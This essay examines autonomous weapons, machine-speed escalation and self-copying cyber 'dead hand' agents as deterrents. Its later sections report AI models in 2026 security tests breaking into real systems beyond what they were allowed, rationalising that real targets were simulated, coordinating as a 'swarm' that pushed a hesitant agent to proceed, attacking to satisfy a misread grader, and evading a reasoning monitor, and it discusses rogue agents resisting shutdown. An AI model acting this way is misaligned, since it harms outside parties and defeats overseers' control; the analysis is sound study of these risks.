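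The river president's country partly fits this description. It is small, faces a stronger enemy, and has given its system decisions that officials would otherwise make. If the government collapsed during a war, it might be unclear who had the right to stop the drones, or who would be able to. But a state that builds a deterrent in peacetime has time to test it, so the argument about haste applies more to a state that switches on an unfinished system as troops gather at its border.

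Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and a priority for further work, and they do not estimate the size of the risk. All three routes depend on smaller states or armed groups getting hold of highly capable AI. War might make commanders more cautious about unpredictable weapons, since a failure could be disastrous, and making an AI system safe may require little sacrifice of speed or performance. AI could strengthen a weak state's institutions instead of replacing them, and satellite images could make war zones easier to monitor. The researchers are also unsure whether smaller wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI would create anyway. They cite two security incidents from the summer of 2026, reported by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as cases of loss of control, but neither happened in a war.

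Much therefore depends on whether leaders at war prefer a weapon they can predict or one that is more capable. There is historical evidence for both. Reiter found that no state had ever let a computer start a war, which suggests that leaders guard that decision. But the US Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because its crews had so little time to react. Leaders may keep the decision to go to war for themselves while their armed forces automate the weapons that could start one.

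## Autonomous weapons as a deterrent, and escalation between machines

Armed forces want autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, for ordinary fighting such as sinking landing craft or hitting fuel depots. These weapons can also deter, because an enemy that expects to meet thousands of them may decide not to attack.

### How a drone force could deter

Drones deter by denial when they make an invasion look likely to fail, which they might do through sheer numbers. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, describes swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap, expendable vehicles that coordinate their own movements. Suppose the river president's neighbour has to get 200 landing craft across, and its defences stop 95 of every 100 drones. If the president sends 8,000 drones,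 400 get through, or two for each craft, despite losses that no air force could accept among its pilots.

Speed helps too. A swarm that detects engineers laying a bridge could attack within a minute, before their commander has moved air defences to cover them.

Resistance to jamming may matter even more. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator, and an enemy who jams the link can make the drone useless. Even a large fleet of these drones would do little to deter an attacker who expected to jam them all. An autonomous drone can keep operating without the link.

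The punishment would be a pre-authorised counterstrike, like the river president's strikes on depots and air bases. An essay in War on the Rocks cites Schelling's "little black box", a device whose response depends only on what the adversary does. The more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test the owner's intentions.

Deterrence by denial requires less delegation to machines than deterrence by punishment, since few people doubt that a country will fight on its own riverbank. But the neighbour may be unable to tell a force built for denial from one built for punishment. Some drones that can sink a boat in mid-river can also reach an air base, and 30,000 of them might look like preparation for a surprise attack.

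### What autonomous weapons do now

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* gives the example of the Quickstrike smart mine. A person decides where to place it, and it then operates alone and is meant to distinguish combatants from noncombatants. ARI agrees that such weapons are not new, but thinks the spread of modern AI into many other kinds of military work is the more urgent change.

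Russia and Ukraine are both experimenting with AI in several models of drone in their war. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, they had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack. An operator picks the target, and the software locks on to it. According to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, Ukrainian military officials say people still decide when to use lethal force, while developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer.

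In a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, operators sent a drone towards a particular petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone selected a target by itself on its final approach, using software that had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

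Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the Zaporizhzhia drone. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and this one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said that the module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the software would attack.

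This evidence comes mostly from one side in the war. As Meduza points out, reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but this does not establish what the software decided.

Experts believe that a autonomous drone strike that killed three Ukrainians was the first time Russia had killed without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Ukraine had apparently done so earlier. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a lorry with autonomous drones in a test about two years before the story came out in June 2026. The technology's manufacturer said that it never went into wider use, according to Lrytas'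 *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). Another Ukrainian company, Saker, claimed in 2023 that its Scout drone had already made autonomous attacks on a small scale, but CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) noted that nobody had independently verified this.

None of this comes close to authority to retaliate. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the enemy, the city, the petrol station and the moment of launch, and the software chose among objects at the site. It did not have to work out whether Russia had been attacked or what response would be fitting. A state could connect such drones to an automatic trigger, but the ability to recognise a propane tank is no evidence that software can recognise an invasion. The drones had no antennas, so nobody could call them back, and in that respect they do resemble the president's system.

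### The case for letting machines decide in battle

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in a three-part series that human approval for each use of force will break down in a fast, high-intensity war. They compare the officers who would give this approval to Lucy and Ethel in an episode of *I Love Lucy*, who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they fall behind and hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

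In war, sensors and drones would require decisions faster than people could make them, and each delay would leave the next recommendation more out of date. To cope, officers might approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what was in them, accept whatever the AI proposed, or change its settings without permission so that it handled more decisions alone. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The user spent about 20 seconds on each target and said they had "zero added value as a human".

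So an AI meant only to advise officers could end up deciding for them, as Erskine and Miller feared it might for national leaders.

In the last part of the series, Hill and Gerras argue that rivals will build such systems whatever the United States does. They cite the shrinking working-age populations of Russia and China, authoritarian rulers' worries about coups by their own armies, and both countries' fear of an American lead. They expect that arms control will not stop the weapons, though it might still prevent a costly arms race, and they think a country needs the weapons to have any influence in the talks.

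This argument, which rests on speed and rivalry, supports letting machines choose targets during a battle. Hill and Gerras do not propose automatic retaliation, and whether the argument also supports that depends on how urgent the decision is. Shooting down 400 incoming drones leaves no time for approvals. A strike on a depot 600 kilometres away could wait an hour and still be as severe a punishment, provided the president's drones survived the hour.

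### The case against

Speed can help win battles, but it can also make a crisis more dangerous. In *When Speed Kills*, Horowitz (2019) focuses on the faster operation and weaker human control of autonomous weapons, and warns that a state which fears losing a war very quickly has a reason to strike first. Laird, in a commentary for RAND, describes the same pressure and adds that, once a war has begun, the fear of losing at machine speed could push a state to escalate, possibly as far as nuclear weapons.

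Laird is especially concerned about how Russian leaders would see an American drone force. The commentary describes a hypothetical war in the Baltics around 2030, in which NATO swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force. NATO would intend the attacks as part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks. Russian leaders might therefore conclude that NATO was trying to disarm them, and use nuclear weapons while they still could. Software that ranks targets by military value would not account for this risk unless somebody had programmed it to avoid particular radars.

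Machines may also misread attempts to de-escalate. A government may launch fewer attacks to make room for talks. Laird warns that a system programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could treat the lull as a chance to press forward, or treat a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent attack.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry about how autonomous weapons from opposing sides will interact. An army can test its own swarm but not how it will interact with an enemy's, because neither side will share its software with the other.

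In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis simulations that varied a rival great power's level of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this level had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and that players generally tried to combine several instruments of power regardless. This is a reason to doubt that leaders will panic just because a rival has more AI. It is weaker evidence about an encounter between two swarms, where shooting might start before any leader has heard about it.

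### How a clash between machines could grow

Here is how this could happen on the river:

1. One of the neighbour's surveillance drones loses height in bad weather and drifts across the middle of the river.
2. The president's system classifies it as a possible attack, switches on a targeting radar and launches two interceptors.
3. The neighbour's software treats the targeting radar as the start of an attack and fires a missile at it.
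4. The president's system has now lost a radar to enemy fire, so it strikes the launcher, and the neighbour's software responds to that.
5. Duty officers on both sides look at their screens and find a battle in progress. Each side's records show that the other side started it.

Machines could escalate a conflict without any equipment malfunctioning, and each response may look defensive to the side that made it. Such escalation is plausible because people already enter the process late. According to Ariga's *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (2026), if a missile rose over the Korean Peninsula today, the warning would probably pass through automated processing, data links and networked command systems before it reached a human decision-maker.

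In a simple model of such an exchange, each side answers the other's last move with *k* times as much force, and each answer takes two seconds. After *n* answers, the force in a single move is *kⁿ* times what it was at the start, so the exchange grows when *k* is greater than 1.

| Time | Answers so far | Force per move if *k* = 1.2 | Force per move if *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10 | 6.2 times the start | 0.11 times |
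| 60 seconds | 30 | 237 times | 0.001 times |
| 90 seconds | 45 | about 3,700 times | almost nothing |

An officer might need 90 seconds to read an alert, understand it and order a halt. If *k* is 1.2, an exchange that began with one drone would by then have grown to about 3,700 drones in a single move. If *k* is 0.8, the exchange would have died out on its own, after the two sides had used a total of about five times the force of the first move.

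Whether the exchange grows or fades depends on the product of the two sides' multipliers, so one side can end the spiral alone if it holds back enough. If the president's system answers with 1.2 times the force of the last move and the neighbour's with 0.8 times, each pair of answers multiplies the force by 0.96, and the exchange slowly fades. Against a rival at 1.2, any multiplier below about 0.83 makes the exchange fade.

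Designers might set the multiplier above 1 on purpose. The president wants any invader to lose more than it gains, and an obvious way to program that is to have the system retaliate with more force than it received. If the neighbour's engineers have done the same, the two systems will escalate as soon as they clash, even though both were built to deter.

The model leaves out a good deal, including limits on supply and the time drones take to fly. At 1.2, the president's 30,000 drones would be gone in under two minutes. Software might order a new strike every two seconds while the first drones are still an hour from their targets, and during that hour somebody could recall them if their radios worked. An exchange would be hardest to stop if the weapons were already close together, as with two swarms patrolling the same strait.

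### The stock-market crash of 2010

No war has yet started through escalation between machines, so writers who warn of "flash wars" use an example from finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Prices recovered most of the sudden loss within about twenty minutes.

In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to an already unsettled market and a large investor's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their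 holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. Then an automatic safeguard halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The crash shows that programs following rules that seemed sensible to their owners can together produce a result none of the owners wanted, before anyone can step in, and that a very short pause can break the loop. We can't infer from it how often armed forces would get into such a loop, since trading programs interact constantly and opposing armies seldom do. The market had advantages that a battlefield lacks. The futures traded on one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. Low prices gave buyers a reason to come back, whereas damage in a war gives both sides a reason to keep fighting. The exchanges could also cancel thousands of trades made at absurd prices afterwards, which is impossible with missile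 strikes.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, explored the problem by having people play through a crisis. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could bring escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, China is the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems. An account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the main moves:

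1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. The United States responds with a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier is not modern enough for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China just watches.
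3. On its AI's direction, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players are baffled, and the blockade fails.
4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sink a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
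6. China fires missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which take casualties and withdraw out of range. China declares victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on. The first human deaths "really raised the temperature", though Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage.

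RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left China to choose when to escalate.

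The Americans' inability to understand the AI's blockade clearly made matters worse, as did the fact that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed low-stakes. The role of speed is harder to see in the sequence of moves. The decisive step, sinking the submarine, came after the United States and Japan had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and people made most of the decisions on their side.

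This was also a single game about technology that neither country had yet deployed on a large scale, and other players might have chosen differently. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with different scenarios.

### Whether a threat without soldiers shows less resolve

RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Schelling explained why in the 1960s with the example of the American garrison in West Berlin. The garrison was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but an attack could have killed American soldiers, and the United States could hardly have ignored that. An attack on drones doesn't create the same pressure to respond. In the game, China could shoot down uncrewed aircraft without killing anyone.

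Leaders who risk no pilots have less to lose by carrying out a threat, which could make the threat easier to believe. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes war more acceptable at home, and warns that this also makes wars easier for major powers to start. It recommends requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield.

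Which effect is stronger probably depends on why the leader hesitates. If a distant power might abandon an ally for fear of casualties, its promise to defend that ally becomes more believable when it can send drones. The river president hesitates because the neighbour could destroy the capital in reply, and using aircraft without pilots doesn't reduce that risk.

A government that replaces soldiers with machines might make up for their absence by showing that the machines will fire at slight provocation. Players in RAND's game did this by changing their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the researchers found that replacing crewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment. But outsiders cannot easily see a software setting, and even in the game China only observed the ships whose missile defences were fully autonomous.

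### Red lines written into software

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, presented as possibilities to avoid rather than forecasts. One is an extreme case of automated escalation. Robots make countries more self-sufficient, so trade gives governments less reason to keep the peace. Armed forces hand fleets of tens of millions of drones over to AI, and governments write their red lines directly into the software. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten the rules.

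At first the automated policies cover little, but their counterattacks are too strong. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line for the other side, which triggers another response, and so on. Leaders who want to reverse this find it difficult in practice, and doing so makes them look weak to their own people. The conflicts multiply, and the machines keep fighting even as the populations they were defending die out. Eventually a global war kills almost everyone.

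The conflict in this scenario escalates if each side's response to a crossed red line crosses the other side's next one. Suppose both the president and the neighbour have three lines: a drone crossing the border, a strike on a border post, and a strike on an air base. If the automatic response to a stray drone is to shoot it down over the defender's territory, the exchange ends there. If the response is to destroy the post that launched the drone, it crosses the neighbour's second line. The neighbour's system then hits an air base, which crosses the president's third.

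Engineers could prevent this escalation by keeping every automatic response below the other side's next threshold for escalating, but they would have to know where that threshold was. If the other government had left its thresholds vague, the engineers might not be able to tell which response would turn a border incident into a war.

The later stages of the scenario need much stronger assumptions. Drones depend on fuel, factories and launch sites, which an enemy would attack. A war between two countries would not necessarily cross anyone else's red line. To kill almost everyone, the cascade would have to draw in most of the world's armed states and continue after their supplies and governments had begun to collapse. A regional war could start the same way between just two neighbours if each had a rule to hit back harder.

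### Pauses, caps and hotlines

The five-second trading pause in 2010 helped because it applied to everyone. No exchange can impose a pause on two armies, so they must either agree on one beforehand or hope that one of them will stop alone. In the simple model, stopping alone works immediately because the other system only responds to moves. It would fail against a system of the kind Laird describes, which treats a lull as an opportunity. A government considering a pause therefore needs to know how its rival's machines would respond, but it may be unable to find out.

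Response caps do not depend on the rival in the same way, but a cap on the total works better than a cap on each move. Suppose each side's system could send no more than 50 drones in any one move. The exchange at 1.2 would level off after 44 seconds, but each side would then go on sending 50 drones every four seconds, or 7,500 in ten minutes. If each system could instead use only 200 drones before a person had to approve more, both would run out within 50 seconds, and the shooting would stop until somebody chose to resume it.

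An enemy who learned the limit could exhaust it with cheap decoys before invading. The president might therefore set no limit on drones that defend the river and a low limit on drones that cross it. This would preserve the drones' ability to stop an invasion while restricting the strikes most likely to provoke the neighbour.

A hotline would be too slow to help in the first minute, but it could be valuable in the next hour, when both sides have reached their limits and their leaders have to decide whether the incident was an accident. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the question of how to end a war happening at superhuman speed and said there are no good answers yet.

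Governments could also try to prevent the ambiguous contacts that start an exchange, but existing rules have gaps. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter harassing an American drone by dumping fuel and flying in front of it, which would have violated the US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. In a tabletop game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, the expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to join or broke them (Breaking Defense, 2024). The arithmetic of multipliers gives some support to this one-sided restraint, since a side that answers with less than it received can damp an exchange whatever its rival has programmed. But a rival that knows it will always get back less than it gave may also be more willing to probe.

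## Cyber agents released in retaliation

The river president's cyber agents could keep attacking long after the drones run out. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes how such agents could serve as a "cyber dead hand". If an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet, the agents would retaliate by themselves. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies.

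### Why a smaller power might want a cyber dead hand

Dubber and Lazar think the idea would appeal most to smaller powers without the money and technical resources for nuclear forces. The river country could not build missile submarines, but it could probably hire good programmers. Even if the neighbour destroyed every drone on the ground, it could not bomb software that already had copies in a dozen other countries, so the agents would give the president something like a second-strike capability. Dubber and Lazar worry that this appeal will lead governments to deploy agents before fully testing them.

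Where the agents must be kept depends on what triggers them. If the neighbour kills the cabinet but leaves the network running, the agents can attack from computers at home. If the neighbour cuts the country off, agents at home can't reach their targets, so the president must have placed copies abroad in peacetime. Those copies would have to infer what had happened mainly from silence at home. Perimeter required nuclear explosions as well as silence, but a cyber agent that waited only for silence might attack because a ship's anchor had cut an undersea cable.

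### Copying instead of ammunition

An autonomous weapon that escapes control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They argue that cyber agents are more dangerous because they can copy themselves. Once an agent has spread across many networks, defenders have to find every copy. An agent might also run in pieces on several machines and replace any piece that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar concede that this would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they expect well-resourced states to manage it within a few years.

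Copying also makes recall much harder. Suppose a state has 500 copies abroad and sends a stop order that each copy has a 99 per cent chance of receiving. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all 500 receive it is below 1 per cent, and on average five miss it and keep operating. Five leftover drones would soon run out of fuel, but five leftover agents that doubled in number every day would be back to 500 within a week.

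Cyber agents can copy themselves, so they are not limited by a fixed stock as drones are, but they could still run short of computers to use and undiscovered software flaws to exploit. A capable AI model needs expensive chips, and somebody usually notices who is using them. Defenders can repair a flaw once they have seen an attacker use it, so each attack may leave the agents with fewer flaws to exploit. An agent that blacks out a region may also cut the power to its own copies there.

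### AI models that entered real systems in 2026

In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. The following year, models from four American companies broke into real outside systems during security tests. None of these models was a retaliation system, but the incidents are good evidence of what capable agents do when they misjudge their situation.

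In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covering four cases. In each case, testers asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

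- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it must be part of the exercise, and attacked it.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's systems, realised that they were real, and stopped.
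- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its explanation of these events. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had attributed them mainly to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

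By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. They also reran the incident with stronger hints that it was real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most reruns.

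In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

A second AI might not catch the mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. Another set of monitors, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

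In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately turned a shared software store into a message board. They used it to divide up work, and some called themselves a "swarm". In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store for unrelated reasons, which wiped the messages, but the agents promptly set up a new board. They also adopted goals from one another. When one agent paused over an attack it thought was unauthorised, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

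The agents were trying to pass a very hard hacking test. Most already had the right answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the days they spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. A retaliating agent that similarly misunderstood what completes its task might keep attacking after the enemy had surrendered.

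Google and Meta reported simpler cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May and reportedly took no information. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Meta also blamed a testing partner's error when one of its models hacked another company, according to Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it access.

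The president's agents could show the same bias in a more dangerous form. An agent built to punish invasions can do its job only if there has been an invasion, so it may mistake a river exercise for one. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody is asking them to conduct a cyberattack and safeguards would block many harmful actions. A state, however, would ask its agents to conduct cyberattacks and would remove any safeguard that stopped them.

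### Fragility, detection and a ban

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections to their warning. One is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision, since AI models still fail in unfamiliar conditions and an enemy can feed them misleading data. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because network traffic follows published rules and carries labels. Even crude worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, have reached computers worldwide.

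This is a good reply about breaking in and spreading, and the 2026 incidents support it, but it does not cover the judgements that retaliation requires. No label on network traffic shows whether a government has fallen, who attacked it or whether a ceasefire holds. Claude Opus 4.7 could break into a company but could not work out that the company had nothing to do with its task. A cyber dead hand that was fragile in this way would still be dangerous, and it could hit the wrong target.

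Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went unnoticed for some time, and suggest that an agent would install full copies only where it found spare capacity. The 2026 incidents partly support their argument. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people handling the July outage did not know how significant this was.

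But a thief needs to escape notice only while copying the data, whereas a waiting agent may have to stay hidden for years. It would also use computing power whenever it ran, and its owner could not easily repair or update it without revealing it. The reply therefore works better for an agent released in a crisis than for one that has to wait abroad in case of war.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could ban such agents, because the agents would be cheap and deniable, and a state could not prove what it had without exposing the software flaws it planned to use. Code also leaks, as it did when hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers released tools from the US National Security Agency, which criminals were soon using. A ban would not stop the governments and gangs most willing to take risks, and it might make defenders complacent.

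They are probably right that inspectors could not verify a ban on building the agents. Their point about complacency is weaker, since governments can ban a weapon and still prepare for others to cheat. A cyber dead hand also deters only if rivals know about it, so governments could at least see whether a state was announcing automatic cyber-retaliation, even if they could not find the software.

### A forecast for 2028 to 2030

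In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". They summarise it in the Just Security article *When AI Runs the Operations*. Such an agent could run a whole hacking campaign by itself, at a level that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. It would also have to keep itself going by finding computers to run on, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

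The researchers tentatively estimated that these agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They took a month of expert work, about 192 hours, as the length of task an agent would have to complete half the time, and extended two trends:

| | Software engineering | Offensive hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task completed half the time | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (about mid-2025) |
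| Time for this length to double | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Estimated arrival | late 2028 | spring 2030 |

They call this a sketch, and the result depends heavily on how reliable the agent has to be. If it must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the software figure falls from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. On the same trend, the 80 per cent figure would reach 192 hours around mid-2030. But an attacker who can easily try again may not need such reliability.

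Newer evidence suggests that the hacking estimate gave too late a date. Just Security had already noted that leading models went from almost no success on expert-level hacking problems in mid-2025 to about 60 per cent by late that autumn. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered new software flaws, combined them, and kept up an intrusion for days across two companies' networks. They also coordinated with one another, which the tests behind the forecast did not measure. Criminals have begun using agents too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attack that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and in which the agents fixed some technical problems without an operator.

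Agents may already be close to the required level of hacking, but their ability to survive for months without an owner is unproven. The agents in the OpenAI incident were using a great deal of the company's computing power, and OpenAI could start shutting down their test runs once it understood what was happening.

Smaller powers might have to wait longer than Dubber and Lazar imply. In the institute's illustrative timeline, the first agents cost tens of millions of dollars, and only the United States and China can build them. Countries such as Iran and North Korea follow one to three years later. After three to seven years, a skilled individual could run one for a few thousand dollars. But OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to soon match the capabilities seen in July, which would shorten that wait.

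### Accidental nuclear escalation and agents without an owner

The institute's researchers single out two unlikely but potentially catastrophic surprises. One is that a cyber agent could start a nuclear crisis by accident. Laird saw the same danger in a Baltic war, where conventional and nuclear forces share some networks. An agent sent to disrupt an army's communications might seem to be preparing an attack on nuclear missiles. The researchers do not expect agents to make governments more willing to start a nuclear war on purpose, since rival states have hacked each other for decades without serious escalation.

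The risk of escalation after a cyberattack depends on how much time leaders have. Governments could talk before anything worse happened if the attack hit banks or hospitals, but they might have only minutes after an intrusion near nuclear command systems. A cyber dead hand increases the risk because it attacks when a war has already begun and the people who could explain what the attack was meant to do are dead or unreachable.

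The other surprise is a population of rogue agents that sustains itself by stealing money and computing power. The researchers think early systems are unlikely to escape control in this way. A rogue agent would have to get enough money and computing power to keep running, pursue the same goals even as it changed, and resist its maker's attempts to reprogram it or shut it down. Many would probably not last. Even if some survived, police and security companies might keep their numbers low, as they do with human cybercriminals. The outlook would be worse if agents learned to improve themselves using few resources, or if a weak or hostile government sheltered them.

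That reassurance applies less well to a cyber dead hand. The researchers count on the maker trying to regain control, but this system activates when its maker may be dead. The state might also have given it money and computers in advance so it could keep running after the government fell. An expiry date would help because it needs no living operator. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, programmed it to erase itself in 2012. An agent able to rewrite its own software might remove its expiry date, so the date would have to depend on something outside the agent's control.

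### Whether a cyber dead hand would deter

The agents can deter the neighbour only if it believes they can hurt it. If the president proves this by pointing to an agent inside the neighbour's power grid, engineers will remove it, repair the flaw that let it in, and may find the other copies. The institute's researchers therefore think that autonomous agents will do little to make cyber threats useful for deterrence, and that conventional and nuclear weapons will remain better suited to it. They cite Valeriano and Jensen, who found that cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 won political concessions only 4 per cent of the time, usually with help from sanctions or military threats.

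An agent that finds its own way into a network would ease this problem. The president could let it break into a replica of a power company's network while foreign observers watched, without revealing any flaw in the neighbour's own networks. But the neighbour would learn only that the agent had broken into a different network. The neighbour might also doubt how much damage the agent could do, because many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure valves, that hackers cannot switch off. Dubber and Lazar want infrastructure operators to add manual controls and offline backups, which would weaken the threat further.

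The agents would also have to identify the attacker. Troops crossing a river make this easy, but a missile from a submarine or a cyberattack on the capital may not. According to the institute's researchers, AI agents could imitate another group's language, working hours and perhaps its techniques, so a third country could frame the neighbour. If the president had blamed the neighbour in advance, as Kennedy blamed the Soviet Union, the agents would punish it for somebody else's attack. The retaliation might also be hard to trace. If the neighbour's grid failed after the president's death, the neighbour might blame the president's most powerful ally.

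Even when the agents attack the right enemy, the damage may spread beyond it. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya worm against organisations in Ukraine. It was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data permanently. It spread through the networks of international companies, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and reached Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at more than $14 billion, although both were tiny programs that could not adapt.

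NotPetya counts against the cyber dead hand in two ways. It harmed countries that had nothing to do with the war, so neutral states and even allies would have reason to disable the president's agents before anyone invaded. And despite the damage, no government treated it as a reason to go to war, so a neighbour set on taking the near bank might decide it could tolerate a similar attack.

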